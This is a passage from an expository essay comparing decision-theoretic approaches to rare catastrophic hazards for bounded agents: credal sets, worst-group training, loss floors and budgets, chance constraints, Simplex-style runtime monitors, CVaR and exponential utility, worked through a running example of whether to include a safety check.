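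Computation is a further obstacle. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduced the simplest version of the problem but did not settle when a low-regret algorithm can run efficiently, and Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give the first efficient learner for a special case in which rewards are linear and both actions and outcomes form a ball. Its regret also grows roughly as √T. They credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the final improvement, from T^(2/3), and language models also drafted the appendix proofs. The paper appeared this month, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it.

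Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm solves every case. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results. In most of Kosoy and Pathak's hard cases, finding the best action is infeasible even when the agent knows the true hypothesis.

An older algorithm handles a few fixed options easily, with regret proportional to √(KT) for K options. It would work for the three programs in the running example. But the 8-megabyte computer in Russell and Subramanian's chess example can hold up to 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, and the bound is useless when K is that large.

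An efficient learner still isn't a bounded-optimal one. Its running time may grow with the number of rounds, while a real machine has a fixed amount of time for each step. Thinking time also doesn't reduce the reward in these theorems, so nothing in them corresponds to c. A designer can use them to work out how quickly an agent could learn what its environment guarantees, but not whether a check is worth the computation it uses.

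### Training for the worst group

Machine-learning researchers use a simpler credal set to train image and text classifiers. They divide the training examples into groups, such as photographs taken by day and by night, and treat every mixture of the groups as a possible distribution. No mixture can have a higher average loss than the worst single group, so the method minimises the highest average loss among the groups.

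Average accuracy is measured over all examples, while worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. Suppose 95% of photographs are taken by day and the rest at night. A model that gets 98% of the day photographs and 60% of the night ones right has an average accuracy of 96.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 60%. Another model that gets 95% of the day photographs and 85% of the night ones right has a lower average accuracy, 94.5%, but a higher worst-group accuracy, 85%.

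Sagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made this practical for large networks. Their algorithm gradually shifts weight towards groups with high losses during training. An earlier algorithm switched to the group with the highest loss at every step, which made training less stable. Sagawa and colleagues also warn that weighting groups in proportion to their rarity may not produce a robust model.

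"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" emphasises regularisation, which limits how closely a network fits its training data. A large network can often fit every training example, so its training loss is zero in every group. The worst-group method then has nothing left to correct, although the network may still do badly on new examples from a rare group.

The method still depends on knowing the groups. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) adapts it to training with privacy protection and requires a group label for each training example, though not when the model is in use. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) criticises the common practice of choosing between models by their performance on the worst group in a validation set, because the worst group may be quite different when the model is in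 use. It proposes giving weight to several groups with poor results instead of only the worst.

For a rare hazard, how the designer draws the groups matters more than the algorithm. If the hazard is a one-in-a-million case within the night photographs, it barely affects that group's average. If it has its own group, a million training examples will contain about one instance of it, which is not enough to learn from. As in the compression studies, accuracy also counts every mistake equally, regardless of how much harm each one does.

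### Missing hazards and overly wide sets

A credal set allows for errors in the probabilities of listed environments, but it doesn't help if an environment is missing from the list. Suppose an unforeseen fault strikes once in 100,000 runs and causes a loss of 1,000,000. The expected loss is 10 per run, a thousand times a check's c of 0.01. Every distribution in the set gives the fault a probability of zero, so the designer omits the check. Contamination doesn't change this, because q covers only the listed environments.

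The designer could add a catch-all environment for anything unforeseen, in which the plain and checking programs both get −1,000 and the idle program gets 0. With contamination, those two programs then have the same worst result, as in the earthquake example, so the plain program beats the checking one at every η below 1. Once η passes about 0.001, the idle program beats both. The checking program, which was the best choice for nearly every η, is now never the best, although the hazard it protects against hasn't changed.

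Giving the known hazard and the catch-all separate probability ranges again works better. If the catch-all has a probability of at most u, the idle program does better than the checking program only when u exceeds about 0.00099. Below that threshold, the designer keeps the check for the known hazard as long as the upper limit on that hazard's probability is above 10⁻⁵. About 3,000 clean runs are enough to bring u below the threshold at 95% confidence. If the unforeseen loss could be 100,000, it would take about 300,000 clean runs.

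A machine that stays off produces no clean runs, so the designer would have to get them from simulations or supervised trials, where an unforeseen hazard may never appear.

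## Do fixed limits on catastrophic loss solve the problem?

A designer can rule out programs that exceed a fixed limit on catastrophic loss, however well they perform on average, and then pick the remaining program with the highest expected utility. The limit can apply to the loss in the worst environment, the expected loss or the probability of a catastrophe. In the running example, these three versions lead to different programs.

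### A floor under the worst case

*The Use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1952) proposes a compromise between average-case and worst-case standards. A statistician first finds the minimax risk, the lowest maximum expected loss that any procedure can guarantee. The statistician then considers only procedures whose maximum expected loss exceeds the minimax risk by no more than a chosen amount, and picks the one with the lowest average loss under a distribution guessed from past experience. The paper calls this choice a restricted Bayes solution.

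In the running example, the idle program has the highest worst-case utility, 0. A designer who allows 1 unit less than that sets a floor of −1. The plain program fails because its worst case is −1,000. The checking program passes with a worst case of −0.01, and the designer chooses it because its average is much higher than the idle program's. Its average utility is 0.009 per run lower than the plain program's.

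A fixed floor avoids the main absurdity of maximin, which switches the agent off to avoid a loss of 0.01 in one run in a million. The designer also doesn't have to set the floor precisely. If programs can't randomise, any floor from −0.01 down to just above −1,000 selects the checking program.

A program that can randomise may do slightly better. If it skips the check with probability q, its expected utility in the hazardous environment is −1,000q − 0.01(1 − q). This stays at or above −1 as long as q is at most 0.99/999.99, so the program can skip the check about once in 1,010 runs, which gains it only about 0.000009 per run. The floor then limits only the average result in the hazardous environment, and an agent that skips the check when the hazard strikes still loses 1,000. To rule that out, a designer has to apply the floor to every possible result.

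### The price hidden in a floor

Hodges and Lehmann's abstract describes their results as a modified version of minimax theory. In minimax theory, the best worst-case program is also the best average-case program for the least favourable distribution. Similarly, a restricted Bayes solution is the best average-case program for a mixture of the designer's distribution and a second distribution that covers only the environments where the program hits the limit.

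In the running example, this second distribution makes the hazard certain, as the worst contamination does, so the plain and checking programs tie at the same weight as before, about 9 × 10⁻⁶. At that weight, every random mixture of the two has the same value, and no other program does better. The floor then selects the mixture that skips the check once in 1,010 runs.

This mixture must be the restricted Bayes solution. It is exactly at the floor in the hazardous environment, so any rival that meets the floor does at least as well there. If such a rival also had a higher expected utility, it would have a higher weighted value than the mixture, but the mixture's weighted value is already the highest.

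A floor thus sets a trade-off between utility and protection that the designer never chose. With the extra weight, the hazard counts as if its probability were c/L, or 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the real figure. If the check lowered utility by 0.5 instead of 0.01, the same floor of −1 would still require the check, and the hazard would count as if it were 500 times as probable as it is. If the check lowered utility by 0.01 but the hazard's real probability were 10⁻³⁰, that factor would be 10²⁵.

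A designer can instead limit the expected reward given up for safety. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2022) describes an agent that may reduce harmful side effects as long as its expected reward on its main task stays within a set amount, the slack, of the best achievable. In the running example, a designer using this rule with a slack of 0.01 would include the check. With a slack of 0.001, the agent could do the check in only about one run in nine. The rule limits how much reward the agent gives up to guard against an extremely unlikely hazard, but it guarantees nothing about the worst case.

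### A budget for expected loss

Engineers often describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and determines the probabilities of the next state. A constrained version adds one or more costs, such as damage or fuel use, and limits the expected total of each. In the running example, let the cost be the loss from the hazard. The plain program's expected cost is pL = 0.001, and the checking program's is 0. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows the plain program, and since it also has the highest expected utility, the designer leaves out the check.

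A budget of 0.01 could never change the decision in this example. It excludes the plain program only if pL is above 0.01, but then pL is also above c, so the program that maximises expected utility already includes the check. The budget has an effect only if it is lower than both pL and c. With a budget of 0.0005, the best program runs the check half the time.

Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, analyses such problems by attaching a price to each cost. The designer multiplies the expected cost by the price, subtracts the product from the expected reward and looks for the price at which the best policy just meets the budget. Altman shows that, under suitable conditions, this gives the same optimal value as the original problem. For the budget of 0.0005, the price is 9:

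0.998999 − 9 × 0.001 = 0.989999,

which is the checking program's expected utility. Since the utility function already counts the hazard's loss once, the loss now counts ten times, as it did under the floor.

With a budget, the best policy often has to randomise. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that this requires at most one extra action for each constraint. Altman also shows how to compute policies that randomise once, at the start, and then stay fixed. Randomising repeatedly and randomising once can give the same expected loss but different risks. If an agent tosses a coin before each of a million runs to decide whether to check, it has a 39% chance of at least one catastrophe. If it tosses once and keeps to the result, the chance is 32%, but a result of "don't check" leaves every run unprotected.

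Budgets are most useful when reward and damage have no common unit, or when a regulator sets the limit. In these cases the reward usually leaves out the damage, so only the budget protects against it. Suppose L is 100,000 and the budget is 0.01. The plain program's expected loss is 0.1, so an agent that maximises its reward within the budget will skip the check in a tenth of runs. If the designer had included the loss in the utility function, the agent would always run the check.

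### A limit on the probability of catastrophe

A chance constraint limits how likely a bad event may be, whatever the size of the loss. Commercial aviation uses such a limit. It defines an "extremely improbable" failure by a probability of 10⁻⁹, and aircraft makers must show that any failure more likely than that won't violate safety limits (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

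With a limit of 10⁻⁵ per run, the plain program passes because it fails once in a million runs. It would pass even if the hazard's loss were a trillion. Maximising expected utility would still keep the check in that case, provided the utility function includes the loss. If the designer relies on the chance constraint to deal with catastrophes and counts only ordinary performance in the utility, maximising utility removes the check.

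A chance constraint can favour the more dangerous of two programs. Suppose one program has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ of losing 10 units and another has a probability of 10⁻⁵ of losing a billion. If both losses count as catastrophes, the limit rejects the first program, whose expected loss is 0.0002, and accepts the second, whose expected loss is 10,000. Separate limits for losses of different sizes reduce the problem. If each limit is inversely proportional to the size of the loss, the rule caps the expected loss from each hazard.

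Whether a program meets a fixed limit depends on the period the limit covers, as with thresholds for ignoring small probabilities. The plain program meets a limit of 10⁻⁵ for a single run but not for a series of a million runs.

The table shows which limits accept the plain program against four hazards, with c = 0.01 in each case.

| p | L | Does the check raise expected utility? | Floor of −1 | Expected-loss budget of 0.01 | Probability limit of 10⁻⁵ |
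|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | No | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100,000 | Yes | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 1,000 | No | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50 | No | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |

The floor doesn't require an estimate of p, which is an advantage when the designer can't show by testing that p is below a limit. The other two limits are only as reliable as the designer's estimate of p.

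### When no program meets the limit

Suppose the machine doesn't have enough memory for the checking program. The only options that meet a floor of −1 are then the idle program and a random mixture that runs the plain program once in 1,000 runs and otherwise does nothing. The designer has to leave the agent switched off, accept a lower floor or buy a better machine. A floor can therefore create a hardware requirement, which bounded optimality never does because it only ranks programs for a given machine.

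The earthquake that leaves every program with −2,000 causes more trouble, because no program then meets a floor of −1. Hodges and Lehmann's rule always leaves some program to choose from, because it sets the floor relative to the best worst case available. That worst case is now −2,000, so an allowance of 1 puts the floor at −2,001. Every program passes, and the designer picks the plain one. The limit no longer protects against the hazard, because of an earthquake that no program can influence.

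A limit on regret handles this better. If no program may fall more than 1 unit short of the best available program in any environment, the earthquake does not affect the choice, and the rule selects the checking program, as minimax regret does. Like minimax regret, it is also sensitive to which other programs the machine can run.

### When stopping is dangerous

In the running example, the agent can stop safely at any time because the idle program always gets 0, but an aircraft in flight can't. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the example of a drone, which gravity keeps pulling down while it plans. Stopping can also be dangerous for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, which needs regular sunlight to keep its batteries charged. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions by a Solar-Powered Rover* (2023) notes that the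 low sun there casts large, fast-moving shadows. A rover that stops for safety may run out of power in one of them.

Suppose the safest response to a hazard in flight is an emergency landing with a utility of −200. The checking program then gets −200.01 in the hazardous environment, which is below a floor of −1. Only the program that never takes off passes. If the designer lowers the floor to −250, the checking program passes and the plain program still fails. The designer must therefore know how good the best emergency response is before setting the floor.

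False alarms also become much more harmful, because each one turns a normal flight into an emergency landing and loses 201 units. Responding to a real hazard saves only 800 units, or 0.0008 per flight on average. Even a check that took no time would lower expected utility if it gave more than about four false alarms per million flights.

### A fast program with a simple fallback

Many control systems combine a capable program that nobody can fully verify with a much simpler one that engineers can verify. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Its aim is to keep the safety of the simpler program while gaining the features of the more capable one (Crenshaw, 2008).

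Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that worked this way in May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system determined that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The main controller was a person, but the same arrangement works with a learned program. A monitor watches the aircraft's state and the main controller's commands, and a backup controller replaces or modifies a command when necessary.

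This division makes verification easier. Engineers have to prove only that the monitor and the fallback are safe together, so the proof gets no harder as the main program becomes more complex. They can also change the main program without repeating the proof.

The fallback has to keep the agent within its limits indefinitely, not just at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that meets the limits now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the controller can keep meeting them indefinitely. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor must hand control to the fallback before the agent leaves the safe set.

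Computing time makes the safe set smaller. Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second per second. It needs 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes together take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car covers another 9 metres before it starts to slow, so the monitor has to switch to the fallback at least 84 metres from an obstacle. A more thorough monitor that took a second longer would have to switch at 114 metres. The system must also reserve processor time for the monitor and the fallback, however long the main program runs.

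Designers can't always verify a fallback in advance, especially if it is also a learned program. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks while the system runs can replace this verification, but then the agent, rather than the designer, has to do the computation continually. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani and Li use a learned policy well inside the region where the backup is guaranteed to be safe and switch to the backup at that region's boundary. They consider checking the guarantee the main difficulty, and they check it by sampling.

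Hobbs and colleagues say that this kind of design lets engineers sidestep the usual trade-off between performance and safety. It does let them improve performance without redoing the safety proof. On a machine with limited computing power, however, the monitor uses time that the main program could have used, and it interrupts the main program near the boundary of the safe set, where some interruptions turn out to be unnecessary. Let m be the utility lost by monitoring, f the fraction of runs with an unnecessary switch and s the utility lost in each. If the fallback always works, the pair raises expected utility when

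pL > m + fs,

ignoring the tiny chance that the hazard makes the switch necessary after all.

With m = 0.0005, f = 1 in 10,000 and s = 1, the right-hand side is 0.0006. This is less than the running example's pL of 0.001, so the bounded-optimal program would include the fallback even without a limit. If monitoring lowered utility by 0.002, the program would leave the fallback out unless a limit required it.

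An agent loses less from an unnecessary switch if it can resume its task. Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes s-FEAST, a system for spacecraft that identifies a danger, deals with it, and then returns control to the ordinary computer. It can also run a test cycle just before a particularly risky manoeuvre, so the spacecraft uses extra computation when the risk is high.

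None of these guarantees covers a hazard missing from the designer's model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that proofs derived from a model no longer hold when the real system departs from it significantly. Engineers can allow for some deviation by modelling a range of possible behaviour, but that usually shrinks the safe set and makes the switches more frequent.

### What a guarantee takes away from the average

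For a few simple problems, computer scientists have worked out how much performance an algorithm must give up in normal conditions to guarantee a given worst-case result. These algorithms receive a prediction, often from a machine-learning model, but don't know how reliable it is. *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem* (2024) motivates this approach by explaining that worst-case algorithms are often too conservative on average, while learned predictions can fail badly on unusual inputs.

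The standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, but doesn't know how many days the trip will last. If it lasts x days, the lowest possible cost is the smaller of x and b. A skier without a prediction can rent for b − 1 days and buy on day b, which never costs more than twice the lowest possible amount.

A prediction of the trip's length can improve on this. Suppose the skier follows it blindly, buying at once if the predicted length is at least b and otherwise always renting. A correct prediction then gives the lowest possible cost. But a skier who expects a short trip and stays for years will pay rent every day, so the ratio has no upper limit.

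Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, let the prediction change the day of purchase without ever ruling a purchase out. The designer picks a number λ between 0 and 1. If the prediction is at least b days, the skier buys on day λb. If it is shorter, the skier buys on day b/λ. Leaving rounding aside, the guarantees follow from four cases:

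- The skier expects a long trip, correctly. The total is at most λb in rent plus b for the skis, and the lowest possible cost is b. The ratio is at most 1 + λ.
- The skier expects a long trip, wrongly. The worst result is a trip that ends on day λb, just after the purchase. The skier has paid λb + b when renting throughout would have cost λb, a ratio of 1 + 1/λ.
- The skier expects a short trip, correctly. The trip ends before day b, so the skier only rents, and the ratio is 1.
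- The skier expects a short trip, wrongly. The worst result is a trip that lasts until day b/λ. The skier has paid b/λ + b when buying at once would have cost b, which again gives 1 + 1/λ.

The cost is therefore at most (1 + λ) times the lowest possible cost if the prediction is right and at most (1 + 1/λ) times if it is wrong. The table gives exact figures for skis that cost 100 units.

| λ | Buys on this day if a long trip is predicted | Buys on this day if a short trip is predicted | Highest ratio if the prediction is right | Highest ratio if it is wrong |
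|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 200 | 1.49 | 2.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.09 | 10.99 |

Small errors do less damage. Kumar and colleagues prove that the ratio is also at most (1 + λ) + e/((1 − λ) · OPT), where e is the error in days and OPT is the lowest possible cost. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model predicts 120 days, but the trip lasts 80. The ratio can then be at most 2.5. The skier pays 149, when the lowest possible cost is 80, so the ratio is 1.86.

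A skier who chooses at random when to buy can get better guarantees. For b = 100 and λ = 0.5, Kumar and colleagues' randomised method lowers the two limits from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.61, although the lower limits apply to the expected cost. Without randomising, the skier can't improve on the trade-off after a prediction of a long trip, because the only choice is when to buy, and buying earlier helps if the prediction is right but hurts more if the trip ends straight afterwards. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) studies such limits on what any algorithm can achieve.

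The guarantees hold whatever the probability that the prediction is wrong, but choosing λ sensibly requires knowing that probability. Suppose the model predicts a long trip, and whenever it is wrong, the trip ends at the worst moment for the skier. Then a λ of 0.1 gives a lower average ratio than a λ of 0.5 only if the prediction is wrong less than about 5% of the time.

This kind of hedge also works because the loss from wrongly predicting a short trip grows by one unit a day, so the skier can buy skis before it becomes large. If the hazard in the running example caused its loss of 1,000 at one unit per second, a program that detected it after ten seconds and stopped would lose only about 10. The actual hazard causes the whole loss at once. A program that starts without the check can't add it afterwards, and randomising is the only way to get partial protection.

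### Letting the agent manage its own safety checks

A limit doesn't determine which checks the agent should run at a given moment. Metareasoning, the study of how an agent should decide what to compute and for how long, offers one way to choose them while the agent is working. It faces the same regress as type II rationality, because deciding how long to think also takes computation. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* therefore uses approximations that predict how much a plan will improve with more time.

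In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and elsewhere applied metareasoning to safety. Their method alternates between a main decision process and a set of exception handlers for situations that the main process can't resolve, and they applied it to self-driving cars.

*Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Basich and colleagues, 2022) describes a later system that runs the processes side by side. The paper starts from the observation that designers can't guarantee safety in every situation an agent will meet. One process carries out the task, and each of several safety processes watches for one specified danger and recommends a response. A conflict resolver then decides between the recommendations. The system tries to keep the dangers from becoming severe while interfering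 with the task as little as possible. The paper reports that the system was effective in tests on a simulated planetary rover.

The simulation is early evidence that an agent can coordinate several safety checks, but it covers only dangers that the designers specified. Even when the processes run in parallel, they use computation that could go to the task. On a single processor, they take time from the task. A second processor avoids that delay, but a bounded-optimal program for the larger machine could have used both processors for the task.

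The strength of the protection depends on how such a system weighs severity against interference. If any reduction in severity takes priority, even a tiny one can stop the task altogether, as under maximin. If the designer gives both a weight, the weights determine how much interference the system accepts for a given reduction in severity. A limit on severity would be closest to a restricted Bayes solution, since the agent could pursue its task freely until it reached the limit.

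Later work has mostly improved the timing of ordinary planning. In *Stop! Planner Time*, Budd, Lacerda and Hawes train a model on records of past planning to predict how good the current plan will be after more computation. Their method looks several steps ahead when deciding whether to keep planning. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) presents a method that learns when, where and how an agent should think, and that did better than several alternatives on two families of problems. Neither method is built around a limit on catastrophic loss. An agent that learned from typical problems would have little chance to learn when to think about a one-in-a-million hazard unless its designers added that hazard to the training problems.

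## Do risk-sensitive measures solve the problem?

A designer can keep the estimated probabilities and still give bad results more weight than an average does. Two common measures do this. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst results, while exponential utility weights large losses out of proportion to their size. Both can favor keeping the check in the running example, but they weight rarer and more severe hazards very differently.

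### The average of the worst runs

CVaR at level α is the average result over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. If α is larger than p, the worst fraction contains every hazardous run, and ordinary runs fill the rest of it:

- Plain: [p · (−L) + (α − p) · 1] / α = 1 − p(1 + L)/α.
- Checking: [p · (−c) + (α − p) · (1 − c)] / α = 1 − c − p/α.

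The checking program's advantage is pL/α − c, so the check stays if pL/α exceeds c. CVaR weights the prevented loss 1/α times as heavily as expected utility does. The table shows the running example, with p = 10⁻⁶, L = 1,000 and c = 0.01.

| α | Plain | Checking | Idle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0 | Plain |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0 | Plain and checking tie |
| 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0 | Checking |
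| 10⁻⁴ | −9.01 | 0.980 | 0 | Checking |
| 10⁻⁶ | −1,000 | −0.01 | 0 | Idle |

Any α between about one in a million and 0.1 selects the checking program, so the designer doesn't have to choose α precisely. But this only lowers the probability below which a hazard no longer affects the choice. If the hazard's probability is 10⁻⁹, the plain program again scores higher at α = 0.01, with 0.9999 against 0.99.

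When α is at most p, the worst fraction contains only hazardous runs, and CVaR becomes maximin. This can happen at a moderate α if the hazard is common. Suppose a hazard makes the checking program stop in one run in ten. At α = 0.01, the program stops in all of its worst runs, so it scores −0.01 and the idle program scores 0. CVaR therefore ranks the idle program higher, although the checking program averages 0.89.

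A related measure, value at risk (VaR), is the result at the edge of the worst fraction α. The plain program's VaR at α = 0.01 is 1, and it would still be 1 if the hazard's loss were a trillion. Like a chance constraint, VaR ignores how bad the results beyond the limit are. Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, give a technique that calculates VaR and optimises CVaR at the same time. It uses the formula

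CVaR = max over y of { y − (1/α) · E[max(y − X, 0)] },

where X is the result of a run and E is the ordinary average. The best y is the VaR. For the plain program at α = 0.01, y is 1, and the hazard falls short of that by 1,001. The average shortfall is 0.001001, and 1 − 100 × 0.001001 gives the 0.900 in the table. The formula also works when many runs have exactly the same result, as they do here, so that no cut-off separates the worst 1% from the rest.

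### CVaR as a set of distributions

CVaR is also a worst case over a credal set. Rigter (2022) explains in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that CVaR equals the lowest expected utility across all distributions that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 0.01, the worst such distribution raises the hazard's probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. The plain program's expected utility is then 1 − 1,001 × 10⁻⁴, again about 0.900.

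This suggests a way to justify a choice of α. If a designer's estimates of similar hazards have sometimes been 100 times too low, that is a reason to set α to 0.01. But if the estimate of p is right, a designer who uses CVaR at that level will keep a check even if it loses up to 100 times as much as it saves.

CVaR multiplies the hazard's probability, whereas contamination adds a fixed amount to it. At α = 0.01, CVaR raises a probability of 10⁻³⁰ only to 10⁻²⁸, so the designer who kept the check against such a hazard under contamination would drop it under CVaR. Neither approach helps with a hazard missing from the designer's list.

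An unavoidable disaster causes less trouble under CVaR than under maximin. If a one-in-a-million earthquake leaves every program with −2,000, each program's CVaR at α = 0.01 falls by about 0.2, and the checking program still ranks first.

The designer also has to decide whether α applies to one run or to many. If the plain program runs a million times with independent hazards, the hazard strikes about 4.4 times on average in the worst 1% of such series. The plain program's total therefore has a CVaR of about 995,600, compared with about 990,000 for the checking program. A designer who applies CVaR to the total drops the check, but would keep it if one hazard struck a million copies at once, as under Buchak's theory. For recoverable losses, applying CVaR to the total seems better than applying it to each run.

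### Exponential utility

Ronald Howard and James Matheson introduced exponential utility into the study of Markov decision processes in 1972. The designer chooses a number θ that expresses how much risk matters, and gives a program with result X the value

−(1/θ) · ln E[e^(−θX)].

This value is the guaranteed result that the designer would consider as good as running the program. When θ is close to zero, the value is close to the ordinary average.

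For small θ, the check stays if approximately

p · (e^(θL) − 1) > θc.

The weight on the hazard therefore grows exponentially with L. With θ = 0.02, L = 1,000 and c = 0.01, e^(θL) is about 485 million, and the check is worth keeping if the hazard's probability is above about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The table compares this threshold across measures for the same c.

| Loss L | Expected utility | CVaR at α = 0.01 | Exponential utility at θ = 0.02 |
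|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 2,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 × 10⁻²² |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁹¹ |

For a loss of 50, exponential utility leads to less caution than CVaR. But each further 115 units of loss divides the probability needed to justify protection by ten, so the designer would protect against a loss of 10,000 at almost any probability, however small. If losses have no upper limit, this makes the problem of tiny probabilities much worse than under ordinary expected utility.

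A particular θ is hard to justify. One could choose it by asking the designer about moderate bets. Someone with θ = 0.02 would accept an even chance of winning 48 or losing 24, but not of winning 50 or losing 25. Those choices seem reasonable, but the same θ gives the plain program a value of about −309, so this designer would rather lose 309 for certain than accept a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000.

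Another way to choose θ is to start from the hazard. The smallest θ that keeps the check in the running example is about 0.0036. With that value, a loss ten times as large would justify the check at a probability below 10⁻²⁰. A θ that leads to sensible decisions for one size of loss can therefore lead to absurd ones for another. Rigter also notes that it is difficult to transform costs so as to produce the behaviour the designer wants. The right θ also depends on the units. If the designer multiplies every utility by ten, θ has to be divided by ten, whereas α can stay the same.

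Repetition doesn't help either. The exponential value of a series of independent runs is the sum of their individual values, so a million runs of the plain program are worth about −309 million, although their actual total would almost certainly be close to 999,000.

Exponential utility is the expected value of a transformed total, so it stays within the average-case standard. A designer who adopts it still looks for a bounded-optimal program, but with a different utility function.

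### Which uncertainty does the measure cover?

Researchers distinguish uncertainty about which environment an agent is in (epistemic) from chance within one environment (aleatoric). A risk measure that covers only one can miss a hazard that comes from the other.

In the running example, each environment is deterministic, so the only uncertainty is about which environment the program is in. If the designer computes CVaR separately within each environment, the result is just the program's utility there. Averaging these utilities across environments gives the ordinary expected utility, 0.998999 for the plain program, and the designer drops the check whatever α is.

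Risk-sensitive measures can also make the opposite error and overlook a rare hazard. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a version of CVaR that averages the results within each environment and then uses only the averages from the worst environments. If the hazard strikes by chance in one run in a million of a single known environment, it is already averaged in with the other runs, and there is no worse environment to select.

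*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total result, so that it covers both bad luck and the agent's uncertainty about its environment. The paper tests this in a betting game. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can bet in each of six rounds, but it doesn't know its chance of winning a round. Its initial beliefs put the average chance at 10 in 11, but they also allow for games in which it almost always loses. The table shows how much money the agent had left at the end of a game, across 2,000 games.

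| What the agent optimises | Average in the worst 3% of games | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | 0.00 | 59.36 |
| CVaR at α = 0.03, using the average chance of winning | 0.00 | 15.72 |
| CVaR at α = 0.03, covering both kinds of uncertainty | 9.98 | 10.00 |

If the agent had a fixed 10 in 11 chance of winning each round, the probability of losing six rounds in a row would be about one in 1.8 million, far too low to affect the worst 3%. Under the agent's actual beliefs it is about 1.9%, because one lost round suggests that the game is a bad one and that more losses will follow. A designer who replaces a range of possible environments with one average environment ignores this connection between rounds, and so can underestimate the probability of repeated losses.

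The results also show that a larger α can allow the agent to lose everything in the very worst games. When the agent optimised for the worst 20% of games, it kept an average of about 20 units in those games but nothing in the worst 3%.

In a second task, a simulated car had to navigate roads whose typical delays it didn't know. Compared with maximising the expected score, covering both kinds of uncertainty raised the average score in the worst 3% of trips from 5.56 to 23.51 but lowered the overall average from 50.16 to 29.56. CVaR with average road conditions scored nearly as well in the worst trips, at 20.65, so the distinction mattered less here. Covering both kinds also took about 256 seconds of planning per trip instead of 74. When an agent plans while it acts, as this one did, computing the risk measure adds to c.

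### Plans that the agent abandons

An agent that reapplies CVaR partway through a run may abandon a plan it chose using CVaR. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with α = 0.1. The agent's first move has a 90% chance of yielding a reward of 2 and a 10% chance of leading to a second decision. There, the agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2.

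At the start, the worst 10% of runs are exactly those that reach the second decision. Taking 0 there gives a CVaR of 0, while gambling gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7, so the agent plans to gamble. When it reaches that decision, however, the worst 10% of the gamble's results are all −2. The agent now prefers the certain 0 and follows the plan it originally rated lower.

A designer who chooses a whole program in advance can avoid this by holding the agent to its plan, as the infra-Bayesian updating rule does. The agent then has to change α during the run. In the example, α rises from 0.1 to 1 at the second decision, because every result that can follow belongs to the original worst 10%. In general, the right α depends on the rewards so far, so the program has to record them. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026), which compares committed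 and re-evaluated strategies for protecting investments, notes that the required sequence of α values is not easy to derive.

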